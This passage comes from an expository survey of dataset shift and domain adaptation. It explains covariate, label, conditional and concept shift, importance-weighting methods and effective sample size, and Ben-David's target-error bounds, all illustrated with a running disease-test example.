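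Storkey's chapter lists six kinds of shift. Concept shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues found missing from the book, is not one of them, but p(y|x) does change in several of the six. One is domain shift, a change in how the inputs are measured or described, as when inflation alters what a price means or a camera moves into worse light. Another is source component shift, where the data come from several sources whose proportions change. Storkey suggests that this "may be the most common form of dataset shift".

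One of Storkey's examples is a product made in several factories. If the factories differ in quality and the data don't record which one made each item, a retailer who changes the mix of suppliers has a concept shift, just as the clinic did when its patients became younger and it had not recorded their age. Storkey developed a method for one version of this problem using a Gaussian process, a flexible kind of regression, but the book's chapters on algorithms did not cover it.

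### Doubts among the contributors

Several contributors doubted how much it helps to correct for covariate shift. Storkey argued that the correction saves computation rather than solving a basic modelling problem, because a model flexible enough to express the true p(y|x) doesn't need it. Arthur Gretton, one of the developers of kernel mean matching, wrote that in his group's experiments with plenty of data and careful tuning, weighting the data had made little difference and had not always helped. He saw more benefit where researchers choose a simple model, for example so they can interpret it.

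Sugiyama replied to the criticism that weighting is unnecessary if the model is complex enough. A model that is too complex gives unstable predictions, so a researcher has to compare simple and complex models before choosing one. Some of these candidates will be misspecified, and under covariate shift the usual estimates of their error are biased. The researcher therefore needs weights to compare the candidates fairly, even if the chosen model doesn't need them.

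The learning theorist Shai Ben-David called the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless the researcher also restricts which labelling functions are possible. When the range of possible inputs is very large, the same input will rarely appear in both the training and test samples. Every training label could then be 1 and every test label 0 without violating covariate shift, because one fixed rule could assign 1 to the region containing the training inputs and 0 to the region containing the test inputs. A fixed p(y|x) helps only if the rule is also simple enough that labels in one region help predict labels in the other.

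Storkey's closing comment was that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use the predictions of a dataset-shift method without ever checking them in the target domain, so some target labels would have to become available at some stage. He expected methods that used these labels to work best. Much of domain adaptation research instead defined the problem as one without target labels.

### "Same task, different domains"

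In 2008 domain adaptation was still fairly new, and much of the work came from researchers in natural language processing. A typical problem was adapting a spam filter trained on a public collection of emails to one person's inbox. Jiang tried to connect this work with the older literature on covariate shift, selection bias and class imbalance.

Jiang's survey also explains why researchers had to choose an assumption. In principle, one can adapt to any shift by weighting each source example by p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y), as long as the source contains every kind of example found in the target. But a researcher without target labels cannot calculate this ratio. If p(x|y) stays the same, it reduces to p_T(y)/p_S(y), and if p(y|x) stays the same, it reduces to p_T(x)/p_S(x). Jiang presents both assumptions and treats neither as standard. For a change in p(y|x), the survey cites a method by Jiang and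 Zhai that removes misleading source examples, and notes that finding them requires some labelled target data.

Jiang also distinguished domain adaptation from multi-task learning, in which a model learns to predict several different outputs from the same kind of input. Domain adaptation has "only a single task but different domains". Sinno Jialin Pan and Qiang Yang formalised a similar distinction in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010), which became a standard reference. They define a domain as a set of possible inputs together with their distribution p(x), and a task as a set of possible labels together with the function that predicts them or, in terms of probability, p(y|x).

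Pan and Yang sort transfer problems by whether the domains and the tasks are the same. If the tasks differ and some labelled target data are available, they call the problem inductive transfer learning. If the task is the same but the domains differ and only the source has labels, they call it transductive transfer learning. They place domain adaptation in the transductive group, next to covariate shift and sample selection bias, whose assumptions they consider similar.

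Since p(y|x) is part of the task, "same task" means that p(y|x) has not changed. When the set of possible inputs is also the same, a problem with the same task and different domains is covariate shift by definition. In the first section's example, the probability of disease after a positive test fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when the disease became rarer. Under Pan and Yang's definition that would be a new task, even though the doctor is still using the same test to detect the same disease. Most people would call it the same task, and a reader who uses the word that way can assume that p(y|x) has not changed without noticing.

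The scheme also places concept shift, a change in p(y|x), under inductive transfer, where researchers have some labelled target data. This is reasonable, because such a change is very hard to detect without labels. But a hospital with no labels and a changed p(y|x) doesn't fit either group.

Deep learning researchers adopted the same setting from about 2015. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2015), trained a neural network to find features that predict the source labels and have the same distribution in source and target. They reasoned, citing Shimodaira's paper, that under covariate shift a classifier using these features would be as accurate on the target as on the source. In the same year Mingsheng Long and colleagues, in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, trained a network to reduce a kernel-based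 distance between the source and target feature distributions. Gretton and colleagues had used the same kind of distance in the 2009 book to choose importance weights.

The assumption became stronger over time. Shimodaira needed p(y|x) to stay the same for the recorded inputs. Ganin and Lempitsky needed the same to hold for features that the network was still learning. Covariate shift in the original inputs doesn't guarantee this, because the features may discard information about the label.

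### The reasons researchers gave

Moreno-Torres and colleagues are unusually explicit about why researchers ignored the most general shifts, in which both factors change at once: p(x) and p(y|x) if x causes y, or p(y) and p(x|y) if y causes x. They say that such shifts are rarer than the others and were too hard to solve.

They give no figures to show that these shifts are rare, and some of their own examples suggest otherwise. They write that spammers and other adversaries tend to produce general dataset shift, and that moving a model from one continent to another can change the distribution in arbitrary ways. Storkey had also suggested that the most common shift might be a change in the mix of sources, which will often alter both p(x) and p(y|x). He gave no figures either, so how often these shifts occur was still an open question in 2012.

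The difficulty of the problem is a better reason. Like Shimodaira's remark about simple structure and Jiang's argument about the missing labels, it explains why researchers preferred shifts in which one factor stays fixed. It doesn't explain why they preferred covariate shift to label shift. Label shift also has a simple structure, and Jiang's survey describes how Chan and Ng had already estimated the class frequencies of a target domain.

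The written record does not settle this question, so any explanation is partly a guess. One plausible cause is the kind of data researchers wanted to adapt to. The inputs differ obviously between a public email collection and a private inbox, or between catalogue photographs and webcam pictures, while the list of labels stays the same. It is natural to describe this as a change in p(x), even if p(y) or p(y|x) has changed too. Covariate shift is also easy to create from any standard dataset, which probably helped, although label shift is just as easy to create by sampling the classes at different rates. Later, the assumption's popularity became a reason to adopt it, as it was for Liu and colleagues in 2022.

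## Why is covariate shift easier to correct than the other shifts?

Under covariate shift, a researcher can calculate how well a model will do on the target without any target labels. The calculation uses a short identity, which most classic methods for covariate shift apply in some form.

### The central identity

Let h be a prediction rule, and let the loss ℓ(h(x), y) measure how bad the prediction h(x) is when the true label is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its average loss over a distribution, so with this simple loss the risk is the error rate. On the target, the risk is

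R_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p_T(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. Covariate shift means that p_T(y|x) equals p_S(y|x), so one can replace the first by the second. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) then gives

R_T(h) = Σ p_S(x) p_S(y|x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y) = E_S[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here E_S is the average over the source, and w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight. The target risk is therefore a weighted average of losses on the source. The losses come from labelled source data, and the weights depend only on the inputs, so the researcher needs no target labels.

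In the disease test from the first section, half the source patients test positive, but only a fifth of the target patients do. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a positive result and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a negative one. The rule "always predict 1" classifies every patient as diseased. It is wrong for 20% of the patients with a positive result and 80% of those with a negative one, so its error rate on the target is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

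A researcher with 1,000 labelled source patients can find the same number. The rule is wrong for 500 healthy patients, of whom 100 tested positive and 400 tested negative, so the unweighted error rate is 50%. Weighting patients who tested positive by 0.4 and those who tested negative by 1.6 gives an error rate of (100 × 0.4 + 400 × 1.6)/1,000 = 68%.

The same idea works for training. Most learning algorithms minimise the average loss on the training data, and the researcher can have them minimise the weighted average instead. Gretton and colleagues, in a chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, write out the weighted versions of support vector machines, logistic regression, least squares and Poisson regression, and the changes are small. If an algorithm cannot handle weights, the researcher can resample the training set so that examples with high weights appear more often.

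### Estimating the weights

Sometimes the weights are known. The follow-up study from the first section recruited only one in four of the patients with a positive result, so researchers estimating something about all the patients would count each positive patient four times as heavily as each negative one. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the general rule of weighting each example by one divided by its probability of selection.

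These probabilities are usually unknown, so the researcher has to estimate w(x) from samples of source and target inputs. If the input is a single yes-or-no test, counting is enough. With many measurements, estimating p_S(x) and p_T(x) separately and dividing often works badly, because density estimation is hard in many dimensions and the division magnifies errors. For example, if an input's true source density is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, its weight doubles. Three well-known methods avoid estimating the densities.

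Kernel mean matching (Gretton and colleagues) chooses the weights so that the weighted source inputs have the same averages as the target inputs. In the disease test, the share of positive results is the only average to match. The weighted share in the source is 0.5 × w(1), which must equal the target share of 0.2, so w(1) is 0.4. The weights must also average 1, so w(0) is 1.6.

Matching a few averages is not enough for richer inputs, because two groups of patients can have the same average age but very different spreads of ages. The method uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, to compare a very large set of averages at once. Gretton and colleagues prove that, for suitable kernels and with unlimited data, only the true ratio w(x) makes all the averages match. With finite samples, they allow a small mismatch and cap each weight.

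Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, describe another method, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP). It models w(x) as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on target inputs and adjusts the height of each bump to make w(x) p_S(x) as close as possible to p_T(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to maximising the average of log w(x) over the target inputs, while keeping the average of w(x) over the source inputs at 1 and every height at zero or above. For the disease test, KLIEP maximises 0.2 log w(1) + 0.8 log w(0) subject to 0.5 w(1) + 0.5 w(0) = 1, which again gives w(1) = 0.4 and w(0) = 1.6.

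KLIEP has a practical advantage over kernel mean matching when it comes to choosing the kernel width. Both methods require this choice, and a bad width gives bad weights. Researchers cannot just choose the width that minimises the final model's unweighted error on source data, because that error is misleading under covariate shift. With KLIEP, they can hold out some target inputs and choose the width that scores best on them. Kernel mean matching gives weights only for the training examples, so in 2008 there was no accepted way to test it on held-out inputs.

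The method of Bickel and colleagues turns the problem into ordinary classification. One pools the source and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell which set each input came from. If q(x) is the probability that an input x in the pool comes from the source, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) × (1/q(x) − 1)

where n_S and n_T are the sizes of the two sets. With 1,000 patients from each population, the pool contains 500 positive results from the source and 200 from the target. For a positive result q is 500/700, and the formula gives 0.4. For a negative one it is 500/1,300, which gives 1.6. This approach is convenient because any classifier that outputs good probabilities will do. Bickel and colleagues go a step further and fit the weights and the final model together, since fitting them one after the other does not in general give the best combination.

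### Why the same data cannot reveal concept shift

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions would determine it, given unlimited samples. The target risk is identifiable under covariate shift as long as the source contains every kind of input found in the target, but it isn't identifiable under an arbitrary concept shift.

Two hypothetical target hospitals, A and B, have the same distribution of inputs. In hospital A, p(y|x) is the same as in the source. In hospital B, the labels are reversed, so 80% of patients with a positive test are healthy and 80% of those with a negative test are diseased. A researcher with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs has the same information in both cases, so will build the same model.

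Whatever that model predicts for a given test result, its error rate in A equals its accuracy in B. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. The old rule has an error rate of 20% in A and 80% in B. Tossing a coin gives 50% in both, and no method can guarantee an error rate below 50% in both hospitals.

The covariate shift assumption solves the problem by ruling out hospital B. Gretton and colleagues also use swapped labels to explain why they need the assumption. Unlabelled data cannot show that B is impossible, so we have to know this from another source, such as an understanding of how the test works. Unlabelled data cannot contradict the assumption either, since a fixed p(y|x) is compatible with any distribution of inputs.

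A weaker assumption gives a less precise answer. Suppose a doctor is confident that the probability of disease for each test result has changed by no more than 0.1. The error rate of any fixed rule can then differ from the weighted estimate by at most 0.1, so the error rate of "always predict 1" lies between 0.58 and 0.78. But the 0.1 limit is also a judgement that the researcher has to add to the data.

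The direction of causation affects whether the inputs contain any evidence of the shift. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* starts from the principle that the process generating a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If x causes y, then p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), and a change in p(y|x) is very hard to correct unless it takes a special form, such as random flipping of labels. If y causes x, a change in the labels may leave traces in the inputs, but these are often ambiguous, as with conditional shift.

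### Why conditional shift has too many solutions

The target inputs are a mixture of the inputs of the different classes:

p_T(x) = Σ p_T(y) p_T(x|y)

where the sum runs over the classes. The researcher can observe the left-hand side. If p_T(y) and p_T(x|y) may both have changed, many combinations of them produce the same mixture.

In the conditional-shift row of the first section's table, 40% of target patients test positive. The true explanation is that half the patients are diseased and the test now detects only 60% of them. But a researcher who sees only the 40% could explain it in other ways:

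| Diseased patients | Positives among the diseased | Positives among the healthy | All positives | Error rate of the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 33% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

The old rule, "positive means diseased", is fairly good in two of these cases and worse than guessing in the third. Even knowing that half the patients are diseased would not tell us which case we are in, because that is true in both the top and bottom rows.

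Counting the unknowns makes the comparison between shifts more exact. With two test results and two states of health, three numbers determine the whole target distribution. Unlabelled target data reveal one of them, the share of positive tests, so the source has to supply the other two:

- Under covariate shift, the two probabilities of disease, 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, carry over, and nothing is missing.
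- Under label shift, the two rates of positive tests, 0.8 among the diseased and 0.2 among the healthy, carry over, and again nothing is missing.
- Under conditional shift with p(y) fixed, only the share of diseased patients carries over, so one number is missing. If p(y) may change as well, two are missing.
- Under concept shift with p(x) fixed, the source supplies only the share of positive tests, which the researcher could already see. Two numbers are missing.

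Researchers can correct both covariate shift and label shift without target labels, but covariate shift is more direct to correct. For covariate shift, comparing the source and target inputs gives them the weights, whereas under label shift they have to infer the class frequencies from the inputs.

*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) calls conditional shift ill-posed in general, because source data and target inputs don't identify the target's p(x|y) without further constraints. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) allows p(x|y) to change only within certain constraints, whether p(y) is fixed or also changes. According to *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018), matching p(x) alone can recover the whole target distribution under suitable constraints.

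For example, suppose a blood measurement clusters around 10 in healthy patients and 20 in diseased ones, while in the target data the clusters are around 12 and 22. If the researcher can assume that a new machine adds the same amount to every reading, the patients around 22 must be the diseased ones, and the size of that cluster gives their share. Without this assumption, the diseased patients could equally be those around 12. Constraints like this can be reasonable, but each has to suit a particular problem, whereas the covariate shift assumption has the same form for every problem.

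### Missing inputs and large weights

Even when covariate shift holds, the identity works only if every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Suppose the target clinic uses a new version of the test that comes back "inconclusive" for 10% of patients, and the old version never did. The source then has no patients with that result to weight. A rule's error rate on these patients could be anything from 0 to 1, so the researcher can know the overall error rate only to within ten percentage points. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* remarks that the source often fails to cover the target.

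A less obvious problem arises when inputs are common in the target and merely rare in the source. Their weights are then very large, and a few examples dominate the average. Gretton and colleagues measure the damage by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of unweighted examples that would give an equally stable estimate:

n_eff = n² / Σ w(x_i)²

where the weights average 1. For the 1,000 patients above, half with a weight of 0.4 and half with 1.6, the sum of squares is 500 × 0.16 + 500 × 2.56 = 1,360, and the effective sample size is 735. That is a modest price. But if only 1% of source patients tested positive, and half the target patients did, the ten positive patients would each have a weight of 50. The effective sample size would fall to about 40.

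The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each record contains ten independent test results instead of one, and each is positive half the time in the source and a fifth of the time in the target. Each test divides the effective sample size by 1.36, so 1,000 records are equivalent to only about 46. More accurate weights would not help, because this figure is already calculated with the exact ones.

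Researchers often limit the largest weights for this reason. In the example with ten positive patients, cutting their weights from 50 to 10 raises the effective sample size from about 40 to about 290. But positive patients then make up only 17% of the weighted sample, when they should make up half. The estimate is more stable but biased, and the researcher has to decide how much bias to accept in exchange for stability. Gretton and colleagues think a small bias may be worth it.

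*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this loss is unnecessary. If only one of the ten tests helps predict the disease, changes in the other nine don't affect the error of a rule based on that test. Weighting by the relevant test alone would bring the effective sample size back to 735. The method therefore uses the source labels to learn a small set of features that predict the label, then estimates the weights in terms of those features with a classifier like that of Bickel and colleagues, and finally trains the weighted model.

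Jiao and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far such a model falls short of the best possible one. For ordinary weighting, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+p)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the sample size, p is the dimension of the inputs, and β measures how smoothly the label varies with them. Weighting in a learned space of dimension d replaces p with d. When β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data with twenty inputs, but eight times as much with two learned features.

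These rates hold only if the learned features keep all the information about the label that the inputs contain, since otherwise the shift may no longer be a covariate shift. Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of the method on six synthetic and real datasets, and the full version had the highest average accuracy.

### When weighting is unnecessary

Covariate shift sometimes needs no correction. Shimodaira and Storkey both recognised that, given enough data, a model that can express the true p(y|x) will learn it with or without importance weights.

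The risk is a sum over inputs. If the model's prediction for each input can be set separately, the best prediction for patients with a positive test depends only on how likely they are to be diseased, not on how many of them there are, so multiplying their losses by 0.4 doesn't change it. Weights matter only when reducing errors on some inputs means increasing them on others.

The disease test shows both situations. A model that can treat positive and negative results differently will learn "positive means diseased" in the source, which is also the best rule in the target. If the model must give everybody the same answer, "everyone is diseased" and "everyone is healthy" are each wrong half the time in the source, but their error rates in the target are 68% and 32%. This difference appears in the weighted source data but not in the unweighted data.

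Storkey adds that the frequency of inputs affects the predictions of some flexible methods but not others. In a Gaussian process, adding an input without its label leaves all the other predictions unchanged, so the frequency of the inputs has no effect. The predictions of a support vector machine, interpreted as a probability model, do depend on how densely the inputs are packed.

Gretton and his colleagues found weighting most useful for simple models. When they made the classifier simpler than the data required, kernel mean matching could raise its performance from near chance to almost that of a classifier of the right complexity.

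Shimodaira compared the unweighted model only with weighted versions of it, and only for unlimited data, which left open whether another method could do better. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) answered this for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. It applied maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, to the source data alone. If the model class contains the true p(y|x), no algorithm can improve on this method's worst-case target error by more than a constant factor.

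They also worked out how the error depends on the shift. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where Tr is the trace of a matrix, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an observation from the source or the target reveals about the parameters. Without a shift, the trace is simply the number of parameters.

For example, suppose a drug's effect is proportional to the dose. A trial tests doses spread evenly between 0 and 10 milligrams, but doctors will prescribe between 10 and 20. The model has one parameter, and the trace is the average squared dose in the target divided by the average squared dose in the source, which is 233/33, or about 7. The trial therefore needs about seven times as many patients as one run at the prescribed doses. Importance weighting would be useless here because the two ranges don't overlap. The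 model can still predict the effect of the higher doses, provided that the effect remains proportional to the dose. If the effect levels off above 10 milligrams, the trial will not reveal it.

When the model class does not contain the true p(y|x), the advantage shifts to weighted maximum likelihood, which Ge and colleagues prove is the best method for some of the worst cases, as long as the weights are bounded. They argue that modern models are large enough to roughly contain the true p(y|x). This is plausible but doesn't follow from their theorem, which requires a sample size above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters, and large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples.

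Even a flexible model sometimes needs weighting. Ge and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues on kernel regression, where the model has no fixed number of parameters. If the weights are bounded, unweighted training does as well as any other method when properly tuned. If the weights are unbounded and only their average square is finite, unweighted training can fall short, but a version with truncated weights achieves the best possible rate.

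### What happens in deep networks

Importance weights can also lose their effect as a neural network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to its predictions.

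Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from a majority vote over nine networks. Still, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

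A large network can classify every training example correctly, so its weighted average error is zero whatever the weights. It no longer has to misclassify some examples to get others right. Earlier theoretical work had shown something similar for linear classifiers. If a line can separate the two classes, long training moves it towards the position that leaves the widest gap between them, which depends on where the points are and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect in deep learning models.

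Byrd and Lipton partly restored the influence of the importance weights with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, or with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy because the effect of an importance weight then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to the shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this concern.

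These experiments assigned weights by class, as is done for label shift. The argument about separable data applies equally to weights that depend on x, but there is less direct evidence for covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, reproduced the fading effect and the influence of L2 regularisation on image data. In its three experiments on covariate shift, weighting hardly changed the test accuracy. The paper describes this result as inconclusive because the datasets may not have been suitable.

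Sugiyama kept importance weights because researchers can still use them to compare models when the weights no longer affect training. A network that makes no errors on its training data will make some on held-out source examples, and under covariate shift the weighted average of those errors estimates its error rate on the target.

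## What does the theory assume about the labelling function?

Importance weights let a researcher calculate the target error under covariate shift. Another line of theory gives an upper bound on the target error, and its later form holds for any kind of shift. Researchers often cite the bound to justify deep learning methods for domain adaptation. One term in the bound depends on the labelling function f, which gives each input its label or its probability of a label, and nobody can measure that term without target labels.

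### One labelling function for both domains

In the first version of the theory, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues considered two distributions of inputs and a single labelling function, "common to both domains". This is covariate shift, and they noted that Sugiyama and Müller's work on it also assumed identical prediction functions. Their examples came mostly from language. Users generally agree on which emails are spam, and whether a word is a noun depends on general properties of English, so the labelling rule should carry over from one collection of texts to another.

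Ben-David and colleagues knew that even when two domains share a labelling function, a learning algorithm's hypothesis class H, such as all linear classifiers, may contain no rule that fits both. Their bound therefore includes the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H can reach, and they assumed that λ is small. Ordinary learning does not need this assumption, because a large training sample shows when no rule in H fits. In domain adaptation, a labelling function can match a rule in H on the source inputs but be far from every rule in H on the target inputs. They believed that such cases do not occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough, because the labelling function is usually about equally simple in both domains.

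They tested the measurable parts of the bound on a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on about 2,500 words from the *Wall Street Journal* and applied it to biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features. With the original features, a classifier could easily tell the two sources of text apart (a distance of 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 2), and the program mislabelled 25.3% of the biomedical words. Random combinations of features made the texts hard to tell apart (0.22) but fitted the training data badly, and the error rose to 56.1%. Structural correspondence learning, which describes words by how often they occur with words common to both domains, combined a small distance (0.21) with a fairly good fit and had the lowest error, 21.6%. The ranking agrees with the theory but covers only three cases, and they did not estimate λ for any of them.

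Two domains can share a labelling function for inputs but not for features, as happened when the clinic did not record its patients' ages. In the 2006 set-up, the label probability for a feature value is the average of f(x) over all inputs with that value, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses how features can lose information when training forces the source and target features to look alike. The lost information may matter more in the target than in the source, and the researcher cannot observe the extra error.

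### Two labelling functions

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues dropped the assumption that the source and target share a labelling function. They defined a domain as a distribution of inputs paired with a labelling function, so the source has f_S and the target has f_T. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman had already studied the reverse of covariate shift, in which several sources have the same distribution of inputs but different labelling functions.

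The 2010 paper has two main bounds on the target error. The first is

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d₁(p_S, p_T) + min(E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|)

Here R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the error rates of a rule h on the source and the target. The distance d₁ is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs. The last term is the average gap between the two labelling functions over the source inputs or over the target inputs, whichever average is smaller.

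The proof moves from source error to target error in two steps. Relabelling the source inputs with f_T changes the error by at most E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, and replacing the source inputs with target inputs then changes it by at most d₁. Taking the steps in the other order averages |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over the target inputs instead. Both bounds are valid, so one can use the smaller.

In the disease test, the old rule "positive means diseased" has a source error of 0.2. Under the concept shift from the first section, half the patients still test positive, but their probability of disease falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The distance d₁ is 0 and the average gap is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the bound is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the rule's target error. Under covariate shift the gap is 0 by definition. Under label shift the gap is about 0.19, even though the disease and the test are the same.

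Ben-David and colleagues expected the gap to be small in practice and concentrated on d₁. Nobody can estimate d₁ reliably from a finite sample without further assumptions, and it also counts differences between source and target that don't affect any rule in H.

### The second bound

The second bound replaces d₁ with a distance based on the rules in H:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(p_S, p_T) + λ

Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of rules in H.

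The 2006 bound used only the share of inputs for which a single rule predicts 1, and the bound can fail as a result. Suppose every patient takes two tests, each positive half the time, which always agree in the source and always disagree in the target. The first test is always right. H contains two rules, each of which follows one of the tests. Both rules are perfect in the source, but the second is always wrong in the target. Each rule predicts disease for half the patients in both domains, so the 2006 distance is 0. Since λ is also 0, the 2006 bound on the second rule's target error is 0, but the actual error is 1. The HΔH-divergence is 2, so the new bound is 1, which is correct.

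The proof compares h with h*, the rule that reaches the joint error λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree plus half the divergence. The source share is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

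The source error can be estimated from labelled source data. The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier of a suitable kind has an error rate of e, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Finding the best classifier is computationally hard, so Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear one. Their estimate is, if anything, too low, so it cannot guarantee the bound.

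Estimating λ requires target labels, and they note that with enough of these "we would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place". Their experiments used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing. They judged λ negligible because one classifier that gives positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights should work for every type of product. This argument is good for reviews but doesn't transfer to other problems.

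Those experiments used the theory to predict which sources would transfer better and how to mix source and target data, and more distant sources did lead to higher target error. The bound was never meant to give a usable number there. It also has a sampling term, 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. With 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, this term alone is 9 or 10, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

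### What happens without λ

The disease test example shows what goes wrong when a researcher drops λ. Let H contain all four possible rules: follow the test, do the opposite, call everyone diseased, and call everyone healthy. The old rule follows the test, and its source error is 0.2 in every row.

| | Half the divergence | λ | Full bound | Bound without λ | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
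| Covariate shift | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Label shift | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Conditional shift | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Concept shift | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All labels reversed | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The full bound holds in every row but is loose. Without λ, the bound is tighter and still holds in the first three rows, but it fails in the last two, where the inputs have not changed. In those two rows it gives a maximum error of 20%, but the true error is 40% in one and 80% in the other.

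The last row is the extreme case, the hospital with reversed labels from the previous section. The inputs are the same in both domains, so the divergence is 0. But every rule's source and target error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1 for any choice of H. The bound on the target error is then the source error plus 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The first row shows that λ can be large even under covariate shift. The labelling function is the same in both domains, but the test is imperfect, so even the best rule is wrong for 20% of patients in each. λ therefore includes label noise and any failure of H to fit the labelling function, as well as disagreement between source and target.

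### How papers deal with the unmeasured term

Liu and colleagues start their 2022 review from the first bound and call its last term, the gap between the labelling functions, "a negligible value". The upper bound on the target error is then the source error plus the divergence, both of which can be measured. They consider concept shift unimportant because it is usually uncommon in popular object classification and segmentation tasks. This is plausible for photographs of cats and dogs, where the picture nearly always determines the label. Label shift barely weakens the argument in such cases either, because a label that is certain stays certain when the class becomes rarer. The argument is much weaker for medical diagnosis, where the same symptoms can have several causes and the gap between the labelling functions can be large even if only the frequency of the disease has changed.

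*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar habit among researchers who train networks to make source and target features look alike. These researchers often justify the method as minimising two of the three terms in a bound on the target error. By contrast, *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) keeps the gap between the labelling functions, and counts it twice, in a version of the first bound that compares a source-trained model with the best target rule.

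A recent example comes from research on making neural networks easier to interpret. To identify a bird, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "yellow belly", and then uses only these to name the species. Few bird datasets label every concept, so researchers often train the concept detector on a separate collection of images. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how well such a detector still recognises its concepts in the new images. They started from the second bound and assumed covariate shift, meaning that each concept has the same definition in both collections. They inferred that one optimal rule serves both and that λ is therefore negligible, so they used the divergence to measure whether the detector could be trusted.

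The assumption about definitions is reasonable, since "yellow belly" should mean the same in any collection of photographs. But the conclusion about λ doesn't follow from it, because λ depends on the best rule in H, which in these models is typically a linear layer on top of a fixed network. With a shared labelling function, source and target errors are measured against the same rule, but a single linear layer may still be unable to match that rule in both collections. Similarly, the yield of the chemist's reaction in an earlier section followed one curve at all temperatures, but no straight line fitted it everywhere. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested their measures on synthetic images with known concepts and report that the measures detected failures caused by covariate shift. That supports using the divergence as a warning sign, but a small divergence is weaker evidence that the detector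 works.

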